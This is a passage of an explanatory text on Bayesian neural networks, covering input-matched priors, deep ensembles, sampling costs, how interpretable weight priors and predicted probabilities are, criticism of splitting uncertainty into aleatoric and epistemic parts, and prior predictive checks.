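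These experiments used small networks and one chain each because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo requires so much computation. But the proofs concern the exact posterior, so better sampling would not remove the problem. The comparisons with ResNet-18 and the vision transformer used ordinary test images, so they do not show how much the problem would affect those samplers. Methods that stay close to a MAP estimate, such as deep ensembles, are more robust here partly because they approximate the posterior less accurately.

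### A prior matched to the inputs

Izmailov and colleagues propose a repair that requires no beliefs about individual hidden units. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the weights w from the inputs to each unit in the first layer get the prior

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI),

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs have variance v, the prior variance is αv + ε. For pixels that are always black it is just ε. With ε = 0.0001, the 100 changed pixels would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to a hidden unit, instead of 5 under N(0,1). For convolutional networks, Σ is the covariance of the image patches. The other layers keep an ordinary normal prior.

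This prior made a fully connected network more robust on altered digits and a convolutional network more robust on altered CIFAR-10 images. The results were competitive with deep ensembles, and the gains were largest on noisy images and images from other datasets. However, a convolutional network for digits also needed a second prior, which constrains the sum of the weights, and averaging over weights still did worse than a MAP estimate on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. Hidden units that never activate during training can cause similar problems in later layers, which this fix does not address.

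The prior encodes the belief that input directions that did not vary in training should have little effect on predictions. This is reasonable for the corners of digit images. It would be dangerous for a smoke detector that never went off during training, because in a fire the network would make confident predictions that ignore the alarm. Under the default prior, the sampled networks would respond to the alarm arbitrarily, but their predictions would probably differ, and that difference could trigger a warning. Choosing between the two priors requires knowing what the inputs mean, which is much easier than knowing what the weights mean.

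### Small datasets

Averaging should help most when data are scarce and many settings of the weights remain plausible, but the prior also matters most then, and the black-pixel problem becomes more common. A hundred images of digits, with 784 pixels each, span at most 100 directions, so the training set has no variation in at least 684 directions. New digits will vary in some of those directions even if the task has not changed. Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian networks can do worse than a MAP estimate when the training set is extremely small.

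The aerofoil result shows that averaging can also help on small datasets, though that dataset has only five inputs and the network about 700 weights. The simulator-based prior of Treven and colleagues worked with only two data points because it contained real knowledge about the function. A small dataset is therefore a good reason to average only if the prior is reasonable in the directions that the data don't constrain.

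### Deep ensembles and the need for a prior

Deep ensembles do well in many of these comparisons, although training one does not require Bayes' rule. Wilson regards them as approximate Bayesian averages. In Wilson's view, a good approximation to the posterior predictive requires networks that fit the data well and make different predictions, because two similar networks add little more to the average than one. The networks need not be faithful samples from the posterior. Training from separate random initializations tends to produce suitable networks.

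Duffield and colleagues show that parallel SGHMC without the random noise in its updates is a deep ensemble. Removing the noise is the same as lowering the temperature to zero. With the noise, the chains converge to the posterior in the long run, under the usual conditions for such samplers. The noise becomes small for large datasets, so they consider ordinary ensembles a rough approximation to the posterior. On film reviews, parallel SGHMC had a lower test loss than the deep ensemble.

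An ensemble can still approximate the posterior very poorly. In the earlier one-weight example, the loss with weight decay has a single minimum, so every ensemble member ends up at the MAP estimate, and the ensemble leaves out all the epistemic uncertainty however many members it has. In larger networks, each peak's share of the ensemble depends on how often training reaches it, which need not match the peak's posterior probability. Sommer and Rügamer, citing theoretical work by Wild and colleagues, say that deep ensembles are a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

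An ensemble's random starting weights can take the place of an explicit prior, even if the engineer chose their scale only to make training stable. One special case is the linear model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, fitted to noise-free data in which x₂ is always zero. Each network starts from N(0,1) random weights and is trained without weight decay. Gradient descent moves w₁ to the right value but never changes w₂, so across the ensemble w₂ still has the distribution N(0,1). This is exactly the Bayesian posterior for an N(0,1) prior. With weight decay, every network would end with w₂ = 0 and the ensemble would have no uncertainty about it.

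The success of deep ensembles is good evidence that engineers can get much of the practical benefit of averaging without writing down a prior. The assumptions a prior would express may still be necessary, but in an ensemble they come from the architecture, the starting weights, the weight decay and the training method.

### Cost and reach

Wilson notes that methods that explore a single peak may be preferable for a fixed amount of computation, because ensembles take a lot of computation to train. Sommer and Rügamer say that sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as training, but now takes about as long once the chains have good starting points. Prediction is a bigger obstacle, because every stored sample has to process every new input. They estimate that predictions can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single network. Storing 1,000 samples of an 11.2-million-weight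 ResNet takes about 45 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. They propose compressing the samples into a smaller set after training, which is still an open research problem.

Shen and colleagues used IVON to fully train a 773-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on about 49 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 12.6, compared with 13.0 with a standard optimiser. Averaging the predictions of sampled networks lowered perplexity further, but only with more than eight networks. The largest language model that Sommer and colleagues sampled in full had 10.8 million weights, and its perplexity was lower than that of a deep ensemble at every step size they tried.

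For larger models, researchers usually apply Bayesian methods to a small part of the network. Duffield and colleagues used ten copies of one Llama 3 layer, which contain about 2.2 billion weights in total, compared with 80 billion for ten copies of the whole model. They also trained a 200,000-weight add-on for Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight model, on a series of books. After each book, they used a Laplace approximation to the posterior as the prior for the next. The model kept a low loss on earlier books, whereas ordinary training on one book after another made it forget them. With this method, researchers have to choose only the first prior, because each later one comes from training on the earlier books.

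Sommer and Rügamer accept that sampling billions of weights is currently infeasible for most practitioners. They also find it unclear how epistemic uncertainty benefits open-ended writing, because a good model may be uncertain about the next word when many words would do. They expect more benefit in tasks where a language model chooses among fixed answers, such as sorting patients by urgency.

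## What is lost in interpretability

An engineer can benefit from averaging over weights without understanding the prior. But in ordinary Bayesian statistics, people can usually interpret each part of the calculation. The prior is what someone believed before seeing the data, the posterior is what they should now believe about each quantity, and a predicted probability is how confident they should be. This interpretation holds for the gardener's single slope, but much of it no longer holds for a deep network.

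### An explicit formula and an unclear belief

Jospin and colleagues defend Bayesian methods partly because these methods make the prior explicit. But they also write that it is "not truly explicit" how a large network will generalise with given weights, so a reader can know the formula for the prior without knowing what it implies.

A prior over weights can imply a very different assumption about the function they define. Let f(x) = w₁w₂…w_k x, where every weight has an independent N(0,1) prior. The probability that the slope is between −0.1 and 0.1 is 8 percent with one weight, 22 percent with two, and nearly 90 percent with ten. Someone who chose N(0,1) as a modest assumption about each of ten weights has therefore assumed that the input very probably has little effect on the output.

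A reader can't tell from a prior's formula whether anyone holds the belief it describes. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) reinterprets the distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting weights as a prior. The resulting distribution over outputs then represents initial beliefs about the outputs instead of how often they occur across random starts, but the mathematics is the same. Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021), in *BNNpriors*, say that the usual normal priors do not reflect our true prior beliefs well.

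An explicit formula for the prior is still useful. Critics needed one to sample from the N(0,1) prior and object to what they found. In ordinary training, nobody can write the corresponding assumptions as one distribution. Bayesian methods therefore make assumptions easier to inspect and change, but not necessarily easier to understand.

### When the average weights give the wrong network

A statistician who fits a straight line can report the slope's average and standard deviation, and readers will know what they mean. The same summary of a network's weights can be badly misleading, even for the two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x.

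Suppose 100 observations at x = 1 average 1, the noise variance is 1, and both weights have N(0,1) priors. Reversing the signs of both weights changes neither the prior density nor the likelihood, so the settings (1.25, 0.8) and (−1.25, −0.8) are equally probable, and the posterior mean of each weight is zero.

| Quantity | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
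|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.19 |
| w₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.19 |
| Slope, w₁w₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Anyone who looked only at the weights would conclude that the data had taught the network nothing, or had even made it less certain. In fact, the slope is about ten standard deviations from zero. The information is in the covariance between the weights:

E[w₁w₂] = E[w₁]E[w₂] + Cov(w₁,w₂) = 0 + 0.99.

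A network built from the average weights has a slope of 0 × 0 = 0, although typical posterior samples have slopes between 0.9 and 1.1. The training data are e⁵⁰ times less probable under this network than under one with a slope of 1.

Removing the sign symmetry only partly solves the problem. If we require w₁ to be positive, each weight averages about 1.09, so the network with average weights has a slope of about 1.19. This is still two standard deviations too high, because the settings that fit the data lie near a curve and their average does not. The mean weights worked well in the IVON experiments because that method stays near one peak of the posterior.

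Uncertainty about the weights is also a poor guide to uncertainty about predictions. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that one usually cannot recover the weights from the predictions, so the entropy of the weights need not match the uncertainty that more data could remove from the predictions.

### What a stated probability means

Jospin and colleagues introduce Bayesian statistics with the idea that probability measures belief, and *It's all in your head* (2026) follows de Finetti in treating every probability as a rational degree of belief, even when its source is chance. Suppose a network with a default prior, an independent N(0,1) on every weight, gives a probability of 0.8 that a scan shows a tumour. If nobody believed that prior, 0.8 is only the degree of belief that someone would hold if they had started with it and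 the approximation to the posterior were accurate.

Tuning the temperature makes it even harder to interpret the posterior as a belief. In the one-weight example with a single observation, the posterior N(1, 0.5) gives a 24 percent probability that the slope exceeds 1.5. Cooling it to T = 0.1 gives N(1, 0.05) and lowers that probability to 1.3 percent. If an engineer uses the second number because T = 0.1 scored best on validation data, the justification is that score rather than the stated prior.

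Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, offers an interpretation that suits such numbers better. Every probability is the output of a prediction method, which simplifies a situation and then applies a model to it. A set of predictions is calibrated if

Σᵢ pᵢ = Σᵢ yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if event i occurs and 0 otherwise. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 1 and being caught in the rain without one costs 3, so it pays to carry one when the probability of rain is above 0.25. If the forecasts are calibrated at every stated probability, the total cost that someone expects from following this rule is the cost they actually pay. Nobody has to believe the forecaster's prior for this to work.

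A Bayesian can adopt a network's predicted probability as a belief after seeing how well past predictions matched outcomes. A radiologist who learns that 80 percent of scans with a score of 0.8 showed tumours may reasonably be 80 percent confident that the next scan with that score shows one. That belief is about the method's reliability and is based on those past results rather than on the prior over weights.

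*Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?* (2024) describes Philip Dawid's 1982 result that a forecasting machine assigns high probability to its own calibration. A machine with a bad prior does this too, so a user can't treat that probability as evidence of calibration and needs a record from outside the model.

Readers also need to know which event a probability refers to. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) shows that researchers use the same language for two different kinds of probability. A probability of 70 percent for "cat" can mean that the classifier is right in 70 percent of such cases, or that 70 percent of people would label this picture a cat. If everyone agrees that a blurry picture shows a cat, the classifier can be right to report 70 percent in the first sense and wrong in the second.

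Past calibration is good evidence about similar cases. Höltgen proves that if a method's average error over a population is 0.2, at most 0.4 percent of possible samples of 500 have an error below 0.05. But the sample must represent the population, and a test set of ordinary scans does not represent scans from a new type of machine.

### Criticism of the split between kinds of uncertainty

Researchers often explain a network's uncertainty by dividing it into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Recent critics argue that the two numbers often don't measure what their names suggest.

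Researchers define epistemic uncertainty in conflicting ways. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner who thinks the probability of an event is either 0 or 1, with both equally plausible. The disagreement formula gives this learner an epistemic uncertainty of 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes. But under axioms proposed by Wimmer and colleagues, it should be close to zero, because only two candidate probabilities remain. Under those axioms, epistemic uncertainty should be highest when every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, but the disagreement formula gives only 0.19 in that case.

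Even if epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part that more data would remove, the usual formula only estimates it, as Bickford Smith and colleagues show. If a coin's probability of heads has a uniform prior, the total uncertainty about the next toss is 0.69, of which the formula counts 0.5 as aleatoric and 0.19 as epistemic. Unlimited data would remove all 0.69 if the coin always lands heads, but none of it if the coin is fair. The 0.19 is the average reduction over coins drawn from the prior, so it means little if the prior is arbitrary.

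A restrictive prior can also shift uncertainty from the epistemic part to the aleatoric part. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, consider networks that predict both a mean and a noise variance. If the true noise variance is 0.01 but the predicted mean is off by 0.5, the best-fitting noise variance is 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26, which counts the error in the mean as noise.

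Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillated rapidly where there was almost no noise. Regularisation made the networks miss the oscillations in the same way. The ensemble's estimates were therefore high for aleatoric uncertainty and low for epistemic uncertainty, when the reverse was true. The researchers note that weight priors cause similar errors in Bayesian networks. When they trained networks on 20 different datasets, with ten random starts each, the predictions varied more than a ten-member ensemble trained on one dataset had indicated. The researchers recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

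The two estimates also tend to rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the rank correlation between the estimates ranged from 0.8 to 0.999 across many methods. The estimates were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting disagreement between human labellers. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 for a network trained with Bayes by Backprop.

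Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is expected. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out that noisier cases are often less well represented in the training data, which raises both, although the correlation should still be low.

A stronger reply is that researchers can separate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by design. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) attributes the correlation between them to computing both from the same predictive distribution. The researchers used separate parameters for each, training one set on prediction errors and the other on ambiguous labels. This substantially reduced the correlation on five benchmarks without hurting predictions. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty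 Decomposition* (2026), epistemic uncertainty tracked errors, while aleatoric uncertainty was almost the same for right and wrong predictions. However, aleatoric uncertainty tracked human disagreement only on datasets that recorded it.

These results show that the distinction can be useful, but they don't justify the standard calculation from a posterior over weights, because the separation came from extra supervision. *Decoupled PFNs* (2026) shows that a predictive distribution alone does not determine the split. In the one-weight example, the predictive variance was 5.5, with 4.5 from the slope and 1 from noise, but a different model could make exactly the same prediction with 1 from the slope and 4.5 from noise.

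Kirchhof and colleagues agree that the terms are still useful for communicating an idea and for choosing training data, if researchers define them precisely. Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the split with a definition based on a decision and its loss function, in which uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available action. This gives the variance for squared error and the entropy for log loss. The reducible part is how much that loss is expected to fall with specified new data. In their tests, the disagreement formula tracked what the next observation would reveal about the parameters better than it tracked long-run improvement in predictions, which they suggest is why it helps in active learning despite its faults.

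### Checking what a prior implies

People can recover some of the lost meaning by looking at outputs instead of weights. Sampling networks from the prior, as Wenzel and colleagues did, is the main step of a prior predictive check. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) recommends such checks partly because experts often find it easier to judge simulated measurements than parameters that nobody can observe. A short procedure for a network is:

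1. Write down a few things you believe about measurable outputs, including what would be impossible.
2. Draw a set of weights from the prior, run the network on realistic inputs, and add noise. Repeat this several hundred times.
3. Count how often the simulated data conflict with your beliefs. Look at how outputs vary between inputs as well as their size, and include unfamiliar inputs.
4. Change the prior or the architecture and repeat the check.
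5. Train the network with several priors that pass, and compare the predictions that matter to you.

Suppose the gardener uses a network with 1,000 ReLU units, no biases and N(0,1) priors on the weights to predict extra growth from a dose of fertiliser. One gram cannot change growth by more than ten centimetres in either direction, but about 65 percent of networks drawn from this prior predict that it will. Reducing the standard deviation of the output weights to 0.1 lowers that share to less than one in 100,000.

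Plotting whole curves also shows that every simulated curve is a straight line for positive doses, because max(0, wx) = x max(0, w) when x is positive. If the gardener expects the benefit to level off, no choice of variance and no amount of data will make the curves do so. Adding biases to the hidden units lets the curves bend. But then a dose of zero can give nonzero extra growth, which the gardener would discover by repeating the check.

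*Graph Structure Learning with Interpretable Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) describes a check with 10,000 simulated sets of graphs. Only about 4 percent had at least three quarters of all possible connections, although the researchers considered such graphs plausible. After they changed the prior, the share rose to about 12 percent.

The last step of the procedure is a sensitivity analysis. The *BNNpriors* software library makes this easier by running the same inference with many priors, including heavy-tailed and hierarchical ones. If the predictions barely change, they depend little on which of those priors is used. Chang notes that the details of a weight prior can have a relatively minor effect on predictive performance, but this needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

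Sensitivity analysis covers only the priors that someone tries. In the earlier periodic-signal example, the two network priors gave similar predictions in the gap, and both were badly wrong. Someone who compared only those two might have felt fairly safe. Adding the periodic prior would have revealed the problem.

The analysis also takes a lot of computation, because each prior requires computing a new posterior. One could in principle reuse samples by weighting each by the ratio of the new prior density to the old one, but in a large network a few samples would determine the result. With a million network weights, raising the prior standard deviation from 1 to 1.01 can make one ordinary sample count about a million times as much as another.

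Comparing outputs also helps after training. In the two-weight network, one Markov chain might visit only positive weights and another only negative ones. Their average weights would suggest that the sampler had failed, but both chains would give a slope of about 0.99. *Why Calibration Error is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (2021) applies posterior predictive checks to deep networks. These checks simulate outputs from the trained model and compare them with the observed ones. Any systematic difference suggests a fault in the model.

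Another option is to choose a prior with interpretable parameters, such as the lengthscale of a Gaussian process or the expected number of relevant inputs in a horseshoe prior. *Predictive Complexity Priors* (2020) puts a prior on how far a network's predictions differ from those of a reference model, then converts it into a proper prior on the network's parameters so that the usual inference methods still work. The user has to judge how much more complex the answer is likely to be than the reference model, which is much easier than judging the likely value of a weight.

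### Whether good predictions are enough

For a strict subjective Bayesian, a prior that nobody can interpret undermines the whole calculation, because people have no reason to adopt a posterior derived from beliefs they never held. Tran and colleagues write that people should never blame the Bayesian method itself for a useless posterior, since it is easy to build a model with a poor prior or likelihood. This defends Bayes' rule, but it makes the result depend entirely on choices that the user may not understand. Prior predictive checks help only partly, because finding nothing wrong with a few hundred simulated functions is much weaker than believing the distribution they came from.

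The opposite view is that good predictions are justification enough. People rely on weather forecasts because of their record, without asking whether anyone believes each number inside the simulation. A weight prior would then be just a part of the method that works, like the choice of optimiser. Höltgen's results support this view for decisions about cases like those already tested, where calibrated probabilities are useful however they were produced.

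The second view seems right for a hospital that uses the same scanner and sees the same kinds of patients as in its tests. When the hospital buys a new scanner, the earlier test results no longer justify the network's probabilities, and an uninterpretable prior gives the doctors no other reason to trust them. The doctors would need to test the network on labelled scans from the new machine before trusting its probabilities.
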